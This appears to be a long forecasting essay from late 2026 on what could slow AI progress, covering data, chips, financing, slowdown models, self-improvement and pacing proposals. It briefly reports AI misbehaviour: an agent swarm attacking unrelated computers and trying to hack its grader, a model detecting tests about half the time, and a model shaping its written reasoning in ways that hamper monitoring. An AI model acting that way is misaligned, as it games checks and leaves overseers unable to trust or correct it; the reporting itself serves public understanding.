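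OpenAI's revenue is an early test. At the end of November 2026 it was running at about $50 billion a year, almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German market report that relays the Wall Street Journal. Even if that figure only doubled each year, it would reach $400 billion by the end of 2029, so missing the target doesn't refute Epoch AI's forecast. But OpenAI has less room to fall short than this calculation suggests, because it has reportedly committed to about $750 billion of computing capacity, 15 times its current yearly revenue.

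### Text for pretraining

Extra compute is of limited use in pretraining without extra data. A common approximation for the compute in a pretraining run is:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is compute in FLOP, and D is the number of tokens the model processes. N is the number of active parameters, the internal numbers that the model uses for any one token. For the best model at a given cost, developers increase N and D together and keep the ratio between them, r = D/N, roughly constant. Substituting D/r for N gives:

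D ≈ √(r · C / 6)

A hundred times the compute therefore calls for ten times the data. Nesov sets r at 120 for the models of 2026 and 2027, and at 240 from 2028, when better hardware should make it practical to activate a smaller fraction of a model's parameters at a time. Models of that design need more data for each active parameter. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text. These are the resulting estimates for the largest model of each year:

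| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Ideal data (trillion tokens) | Ideal data ÷ available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 | 0.8 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 | 1.75 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 | 4.5 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 | 9 |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 2,000 | 10 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 | 15 |

When the ideal amount of data exceeds the supply, developers can continue pretraining by repeating the same data and by making the model larger than would otherwise be efficient. Nesov divides the shortfall equally between the two methods. The model of 2031 would go through all 200 trillion tokens about four times and have about four times the ideal number of active parameters. Nesov considers up to four or five passes plausible.

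Some of the benefit of extra compute is lost this way. Nesov roughly estimates that the improvement from 2028 to 2031 will be about two-thirds of the improvement from 2026 to 2028, spread over three years instead of two. Pretraining would then contribute a little under half as much progress per year as before. Unless something else made up for it, overall progress would slow, but it would still be far from a plateau. Nesov adds that a new method could make the forecast wrong at any time.

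The 200 trillion figure is also uncertain. Companies don't publish the size of their collections, and one reader of Nesov's estimates suggested that code and other material from users could make them very large. Epoch AI expects human text to become scarce but thinks developers can make up for the shortage with images, video and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Reinforcement learning produces synthetic data because each attempt at a problem that passes the check is a new training example.

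A shortage of text might slow AI progress in programming less than in medicine, because machines can check code more easily than medical judgements. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become increasingly valuable. Hospitals have a great deal of it, but AI developers would need the right to use it.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Chip makers increased the supply of AI computing capacity about a thousandfold between early 2022 and the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). They could do it so quickly because they were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, in factories that could switch to AI chips. Once those factories have switched, supply can grow only as fast as companies improve them or build new ones.

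There were signs of shortage in 2026. Second Thoughts describes frequent outages at Anthropic and several attempts to free up capacity that accidentally made its coding tool worse. *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that advanced chips and power for data centres were still in short supply across the industry in October. Microsoft reduced its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The cut is less than 3% of its $175 billion plan.

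Memory limits how large a model can be. To produce each token, chips have to read the model's active parameters from fast memory beside the processor, and a model spread over too many machines responds too slowly. Nesov estimates that memory was the tightest constraint in 2024, when a developer had enough compute to pretrain a model with about 4 trillion total parameters, but the available servers could run only about 1 trillion at an acceptable speed. By 2026 one rack of Nvidia's newer chips could handle about 20 trillion, twice what the largest model needed. If Nvidia delivers its next generations on schedule, memory should remain adequate through 2031, and pretraining compute will be the tighter limit. These estimates do not cover whether memory makers can produce enough for everyone who wants such racks.

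New electricity supply takes longer to add. Large American power stations have historically taken two to six years to build, and Meta does not expect its Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready until late 2029 or 2030. Developers can avoid some of the wait by spreading a training run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) attributes slower and more expensive construction during the year to a power shortage and higher borrowing costs.

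In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Part of the increase presumably reflects higher prices, so compute grew less than spending, but physical shortages had clearly not stopped construction from expanding. For 2027, a shortage of money looks like a more immediate risk than physical shortages.

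### What investors will pay for

The largest technology companies used to finance their data centres from their profits. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left from their operations after capital spending. Finance.ua reports that they were $45.2 billion short a year later. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 capital spending of those three companies, Microsoft and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. Of the five, only Microsoft covered its spending from its own operations in the third quarter of 2026.

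AI shares fell repeatedly from late October. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, after investors saw the quarterly results and a poor forecast from the chip maker Intel. Investors also worried that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections would lead to stricter regulation and more obstacles to construction, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. On 4 December the news about OpenAI's revenue set off another fall in after-hours trading.

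The supply of compute depends more on borrowing costs than on share prices. The yield on 2031 bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and had about $47 billion of debt, rose to almost 18% in November. At that rate, yearly interest on a new loan for a data centre would be nearly a fifth of the amount borrowed, while the chips inside lost value. The price of insurance against default also reached record highs for Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, Google's parent company. A long period of expensive borrowing would probably hurt companies such as CoreWeave first, and the AI developers that rent from them soon after.

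The largest technology companies still planned to spend more in 2027. Alphabet said in late October that its capital spending would increase significantly. Bank of America estimated that the largest companies' capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). But in the bank's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

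Customers gave the companies some reason to continue. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American firms between May and July, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year. But the survey and Alphabet's plans both came before most of the fall in share prices, so the companies' next quarterly results, in early 2027, will better indicate whether the plans have survived.

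A cut in spending would take time to affect AI, because companies will probably finish most of the data centres already under construction. A decision to spend less in 2027 might not affect the supply of compute until 2028 or 2029. Level spending would still add compute. The four companies that Fitzgerald follows have made a little over $2 trillion of capital investments in their whole history, and another year at the 2026 level would add more than a third to that and buy better chips. Compute would stop growing altogether only if investors became much more pessimistic than they were in early December.

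### Models that need less compute

Many of these forecasts assume that a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute. Nesov estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest model of 2026, and *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, estimates about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic.

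On Nesov's assumptions, the cluster behind a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need three months for it, and could do a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a week. If a week is enough for most new models, a developer could make much larger ones without buying more chips. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* quotes McCandlish as saying that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. METR likewise found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

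Nesov replied to backslashN that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. Nesov still lowered several estimates, including the compute for Anthropic's next and larger model, from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With r at 120, the data formula then gives about 170 trillion tokens, within the assumed supply of 200 trillion. On the old estimate, text would have run short in 2027. If the new estimate is right and later models are smaller in proportion, the shortage would come later and be less severe.

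Anthropic may be unusual, though. McCandlish believes the company uses compute more efficiently than its competitors, but it can't see their figures. The low number may even be partly due to a shortage of chips. Anthropic had trouble serving its customers in 2026, so it had good reason to keep its training runs small and leave more chips for customers.

The disclosure also covers only the compute that went into the models. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial takes compute that doesn't count towards the finished model. Epoch AI expects scarce compute to slow AI progress partly because researchers would have to run fewer or smaller experiments. Automating the research wouldn't remove the problem, since automated researchers would need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. McCandlish expects automated research to speed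 up progress even if training runs don't grow much, but still calls compute an important foundation of AI development. Nobody outside the companies knows how many experiments went into the algorithms behind the 2026 models, so it is hard to say how much progress would slow if the number of chips stopped growing.

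## Models of how many years a slowdown would last or cost

Two models estimate how much AI progress would slow if companies added compute more slowly or stopped adding it. They express the slowdown as a delay, meaning how many years later an ability would arrive. Other models address the chance that AI speeds up its own development enough to make up for the missing compute.

### When better algorithms also need compute

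If better algorithms came from clever researchers alone, a shortage of chips would slow one source of progress and leave another intact. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute too. A shortage then slows both. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

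dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the compute used to train models. A is a multiplier for better algorithms, so if A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many. F converts the product of A and C into a time horizon. E is the compute used for experiments, and dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve. The constant β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments.

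If E stopped growing, each new improvement would be harder to find than the last, with no extra compute to find it, and algorithmic progress would fade. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, a company has to keep multiplying its experiments. If experiments and model training also keep the same shares of total compute, everything on the right-hand side depends on how fast that total grows. The model then reduces to a simple formula:

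future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here is logarithmic. Halving a growth rate of fivefold a year therefore gives the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year.

Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, and then compute growth halves. The formula gives a new doubling time of eight months. Going from a working day of eight hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 4.4 doublings, or 17.5 months at the old pace and 35 at the new one. The one-month horizon therefore arrives about a year and a half late. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, is eight doublings from a working day and arrives 32 months late.

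Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model against two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Developers used much the same methods for every size within a family, so differences between large and small models mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over a roughly 10,000-fold range. The line flattened a little at the top, which could mean diminishing returns to compute.

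The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, as reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. If returns to compute diminish, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

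A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because developers reach the easier ones before it begins. Models can complete longer tasks at 50% reliability than at 80%, so more of the progress toward month-long tasks at 80% reliability happens during the slowdown. Diminishing returns delay every milestone, which also pushes more of the progress toward each one into the slow period.

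Frontier models are already ahead of these dates. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from GPT-5's three-hour horizon in August 2025, that pace would have led to a horizon of a 40-hour working week in late 2027, but frontier models reached it by November 2026. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach a working month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. If the pace then halved at the start of 2028, a horizon of a working year would arrive only about half a year late. The long delays now apply to abilities that are still far off, which may well include reliable work on the messy real cases that specialists handle.

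The faster doubling also raises a doubt about the premise that horizon growth depends only on compute growth. If the premise holds, a near-doubling of horizon growth requires a near-doubling of compute growth. METR ruled out faster growth in compute for model training at Anthropic. But the formula also includes compute for experiments, and some sceptics, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute that has grown even faster than capability. There isn't enough public data to tell whether compute growth explains the gains.

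Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. With estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers had grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that their model assumes AI systems doing research cannot speed up progress without more compute.

### If compute stopped growing altogether

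The AI Futures Model, a simulation from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, does include AI that helps with research. One of its developers used it to see what would happen if compute for both experiments and model training stopped growing on a given date. The main milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at an AI company. The next is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of mental work. These are the results with one forecaster's settings:

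| Compute stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

If growth in compute stops at the start of 2029 instead of 2027, the delay to the automated coder falls from nine years to about one. Companies would keep using the chips they already had, and because compute for experiments was roughly tripling each year, a company would have up to nine times as much by the later date. It would also have about 1.2 years of normal progress left before the automated coder, instead of three.

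A halt in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress only gradually. From interviews and surveys, the developers estimate that ten times the compute for experiments gives about 2.5 times the research effort. By their rough calculation, growing compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growing staff for the rest. Researchers work just as fast immediately after a halt. But as the easier ideas run out and research effort grows more slowly, algorithmic progress falls towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first dozen years.

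Growth in compute for model training, which supplies roughly the other half of progress, stops immediately. The remaining half of progress slows to half its speed, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its earlier rate, and three years' worth takes about twelve. If the halt comes in 2029, the automated coder arrives before most of this loss has built up.

The calculation relies on survey answers and simplified formulas, and the developer thought that several omissions roughly cancelled out. A complete halt in January 2027 is also unrealistic, because so many data centres are under construction. A halt in 2029 is closer to what a collapse in investment might do, though it is still harsher than level spending. On these settings, superintelligence would arrive in 2035 after a 2029 halt, two years before a medical student who starts in 2027 qualifies as a specialist. After a 2027 halt,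 it would arrive no earlier than about 2044.

### When AI research feeds on itself

Better AI speeds up research, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people only if each gain in capability speeds up research by more than it raises the work needed for the next gain. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. If the next gain of the same size requires 10% more work, it takes about 8% less time than the last one. If it requires 30% more work, it takes about 8% more time, and progress slows unless the company adds chips or people.

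Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With simpler symbols than theirs, the condition is:

a + b · c > 1

Here a is the effect of more efficient algorithms on the speed of further improvements, apart from any help from AI. The effect of more capable AI on that speed is b, and the effect of more efficient algorithms on AI's capability is c. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. If the sum is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of chips and researchers. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless those inputs grow.

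Any of these numbers can change. If AI agents lack the judgement to choose good experiments, or have too few chips to run them, b falls, so an acceleration could begin and then stall. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit on speed, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor. Capability can grow without bound in a finite time only if that interval, which now includes weeks or months of pretraining, shrinks rapidly towards zero.

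### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, estimated on 27 September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, so he is arguing against a runaway acceleration rather than forecasting a slowdown.

Much of Naam's case rests on how little research AI does without help. At OpenAI, models completed without human intervention 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. From January to July, their time horizon at 80% reliability, meaning the length of task they could complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index implied about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, or 16 times as long. Naam concedes that the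 two estimates are based on different sets of tasks. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none autonomously.

These figures have held up fairly well. Naam later looked at OpenAI's data up to October and still found slow growth on real projects. METR reported in November that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's researchers, but according to The Indian Express, METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

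Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating, according to Noahpinion's summary of the debate, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. METR's finding of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, undercut that argument. A hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR judged that none of these could explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The size of the acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as thezvi recalls.

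Autonomy is also an imperfect measure of the loop's strength. An assistant that needs human help on one task in five can still save a researcher a lot of time. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from that figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

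Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to the threshold than Naam does. In their calibration, the loop reaches the threshold if each additional point on Epoch's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by four, and a 9% gain would multiply it by 2.4. On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to reach the threshold, and they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and stress how uncertain both the data and the model are.

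METR's measurement allows a rough comparison of these estimates. If the loop has a fifth of the required strength, each gain brings a further gain a fifth as large, and so on, for a total of 1.25 times the original gain. At a tenth of the required strength the total is 1.11 times, and at Cunningham and colleagues' 60% it is 2.5 times. METR's figures imply that AI's help had made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without it. A loop that produced this speedup would have nearly 40% of the required strength, more than Naam's estimate and less than Cunningham and colleagues'.

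This comparison assumes that the effect has settled, which it may not have. If a company adopts tools that double its researchers' output once, its progress speeds up and then slows as ideas get harder to find. One year of faster progress looks much the same whether the speedup will fade or last. If the productivity gain was a one-off, Anthropic's pace should drop back during 2027 or 2028, even without a chip shortage, unless new models keep making its researchers faster.

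Some economists expect diminishing returns to slow AI progress. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each further unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the one before, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and compute a company puts on a problem, the more of the work is lost or repeated.

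The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. In both fields a machine can check many of the answers, and much progress comes from persistence and connecting known ideas. Patel estimates that an automated researcher, working faster and around the clock, could do about 50 times as much in a week as a person. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do a researcher's whole job, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

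If that is right, past returns to AI assistance may be a poor guide to what follows full automation. But automated researchers would still have to share chips for their experiments, and Patel's 50-fold figure measures work done, so the resulting progress could be much smaller. The evidence up to December 2026 shows a feedback loop that is strong enough to matter but probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If so, a compute shortage would still slow AI, though probably by less than a model without automated researchers implies.

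### Whether the field is running short of ideas

Researchers who all pursue the same approach may make the next idea harder to find. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly attention fell on them with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient barely moved for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017. Of the 918,862 moves researchers made between subfields, 54% ended in AI.

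Lu and colleagues also tried to count living ideas. They treated a noun as a living idea once at least ten papers a year had used it for two years in a row, and as dead after three years below that level. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and later fell below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and severe after the Transformer. The curve has already begun to bend down since large language models took off in 2022, but they consider that period too short for a firm conclusion.

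Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words. The data also can't separate the Transformer's influence from that of the money and computing power that poured into AI in the same years. And they leave out unpublished company research, which probably produced many of the better algorithms behind the models of 2026. Measured progress sped up while researchers' attention narrowed, so the narrowing has evidently not slowed frontier models so far.

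The study is more relevant to how long a slowdown would last if present methods stopped improving. Progress would then depend on finding a successor, which could take longer with fewer people exploring alternatives. Neural networks, the basis of all current frontier models, were a minority interest for decades. The three breakthroughs in the study came about five years apart, but two intervals are very little evidence for a forecast.

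### From assumptions to years

The middle column of the table shows how long progress stays slow, and the last column shows the resulting delay. A long slowdown can cause a short delay if AI is already close to the ability in question. The estimate that restarts from November 2026 uses the 3.6-month doubling time until 2028 and half that pace afterwards.

| Assumption | How long progress stays slow | What arrives late, and by how much |
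|---|---|---|
| Compute growth halves, and the doubling time goes from four months to eight | As long as compute growth stays halved | From a one-day to a one-month horizon: 1.5 years |
| Compute follows OpenAI's 2025 projection (Whitfill and colleagues) | From about 2028, with no end in the model | One-month horizon: about 4 years at 50% reliability, 7 at 80% |
| The same, with diminishing returns to compute | From about 2028, with no end in the model | One-week horizon: 7 years, a forecast that events have overtaken |
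| Horizon growth halves in 2028, restarting from November 2026 | From 2028, as long as growth stays halved | One-year horizon: about half a year |
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2029 (AI Futures Model) | About 6 years, until superintelligence | Automated coder: 1 year; superintelligence: about 4 years |
| Compute stops growing at the start of 2027 (AI Futures Model) | At least 17 years, until superintelligence | Automated coder: 9 years; superintelligence: at least 13 years |
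| AI's help with research was a one-off gain | From 2027 or 2028, until another source of progress picks up | No estimate |
| AI research comes to sustain its own acceleration | Until the loop passes the threshold | Little, if that happens soon |
| Present methods stop improving | Until the next breakthrough, perhaps 5 years | Up to the length of the wait |

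## Slowing by choice: company limits and proposed laws

Shortages and diminishing returns would slow AI against the wishes of the companies that build it, but those companies or their governments could also slow it on purpose. During 2026, many people in the industry came to favour doing so. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Later proposals range from a two-week wait inside one company to an international pause of several years.

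### Amodei's two essays

The most detailed plan comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

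Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks that by 2026 they could use the extra time, and that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His essay proposed three steps, during which model training would continue. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

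On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) gives the details. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a new model's risks before starting to train it, using it internally or releasing it. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks or lacked the safeguards required for its level of capability. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.

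Risk reports, tests and evaluators delay a model only if someone acts on the findings. thezvi supports all three but doubts they would have much effect. A company could write a report that satisfies the law but reveals little, and evaluators are not yet getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. The power to block a model could slow frontier AI development much more, because it covers training and internal use and has no fixed end. The length of the delay would depend on where lawmakers set the thresholds and how readily officials used the power.

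### What a waiting period would buy

The waiting period is the only one of Amodei's proposals with a specified length, so its effect is the easiest to estimate. Research continues during the wait because staff can still use the previous model. Suppose the old model makes a company's research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it 2.2 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would take about 55 days with the new one, so the wait delays its research by about five days. If the new model made research four times as fast instead of 2.2, the delay would be 30 days.

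Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the total effect with a simulation from the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, a 60-day wait after each new frontier model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If the pattern holds beyond 60 days, a 90-day wait would delay it by about six months. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

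That result comes from one simulation, and a fixed wait has more effect when new models come quickly. Sixty days is a sixth of the time between models released once a year, but half the time between models released every four months. The rule is therefore better suited to restraining a runaway acceleration, as Amodei intended, than to slowing progress at its present pace.

A much stricter rule could ban all use of AI in AI research. A ban would cut Anthropic's pace by a little over a third, if METR's uncertain estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's work is right. At that rate, progress would fall a year behind after more than two and a half years, though the effect would grow as AI took over more of the research.

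### What companies have done so far

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier, though staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. On Gould and Bostock's figures, the policy would delay superintelligence by about five weeks.

The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if its security and safety work hasn't progressed enough by then. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, many of them from reinforcement learning and pretraining, and was moving more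 than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. The transfers may slow capability research too. But the delay could set progress back less than its length suggests, because smaller experiments continued and reinforcement learning can improve a model that has finished pretraining.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software engineer, points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. The essay also notes that the company's stock-market prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a postponement of "more than a month", so the announcement on 30 November was only partly new. The prospectus makes the delay more believable, though, since a false statement there would carry legal risk.

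OpenAI has also stopped work for short periods. It paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Its largest planned training run reportedly remained on hold in mid-September. Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the public got a new model perhaps a month later than planned.

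OpenAI released Astra even though testing hadn't settled whether it was safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says that the people who tested it couldn't tell, partly because about half the time the model detected that it was being tested.

Some of these measures affect only release. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and in November it paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A company can still use an unreleased model to develop the next one, so limits on release slow public access without slowing frontier development.

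### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's proposal would limit capability itself. In the essay that disclosed the company's pretraining losses, Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until researchers reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set the next limit. The milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning steps a model writes out.

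Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, but OpenAI has not proposed a number for the limit. A limit of 0.70 could take effect soon, because OpenAI would get there from 0.76 in less than five months if loss kept falling at its 2026 rate. Developers would then have to wait for the milestone, so a shared limit could last for years. Monitoring may even be getting harder. According to IT之家, Kaplan observed that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to.

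Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but doubts that loss can serve as the limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two further objections. Developers could, with almost no sacrifice, change their methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. They could also respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

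Some evidence supports Kaplan's preference for larger pretrained models. Anthropic's automated score for misaligned behaviour falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But models have also become more aware of being tested, which may make them look better behaved than they are.

The objection about reinforcement learning matters most for how long a slowdown would last. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss barely changed, so a limit on loss alone would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki had acknowledged this weakness, which is one reason the proposal includes other measurements. Kaplan would add a combined benchmark score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Using all of these would make the limit harder to get around,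 but competitors would also find it harder to agree on.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman went further and called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people could lose control of even an AI with good values if they no longer understood it. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control to it.

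OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI points out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Until companies settle those points, nobody can estimate how much time the proposal would add. Leicht (2026) argues more broadly in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it, though he expects governments to attempt it soon.

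### Competitors, Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, but each of them would lose ground by slowing alone. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If a competitor's model becomes the most capable during one company's delay, the frontier is also held back for less time than that company is.

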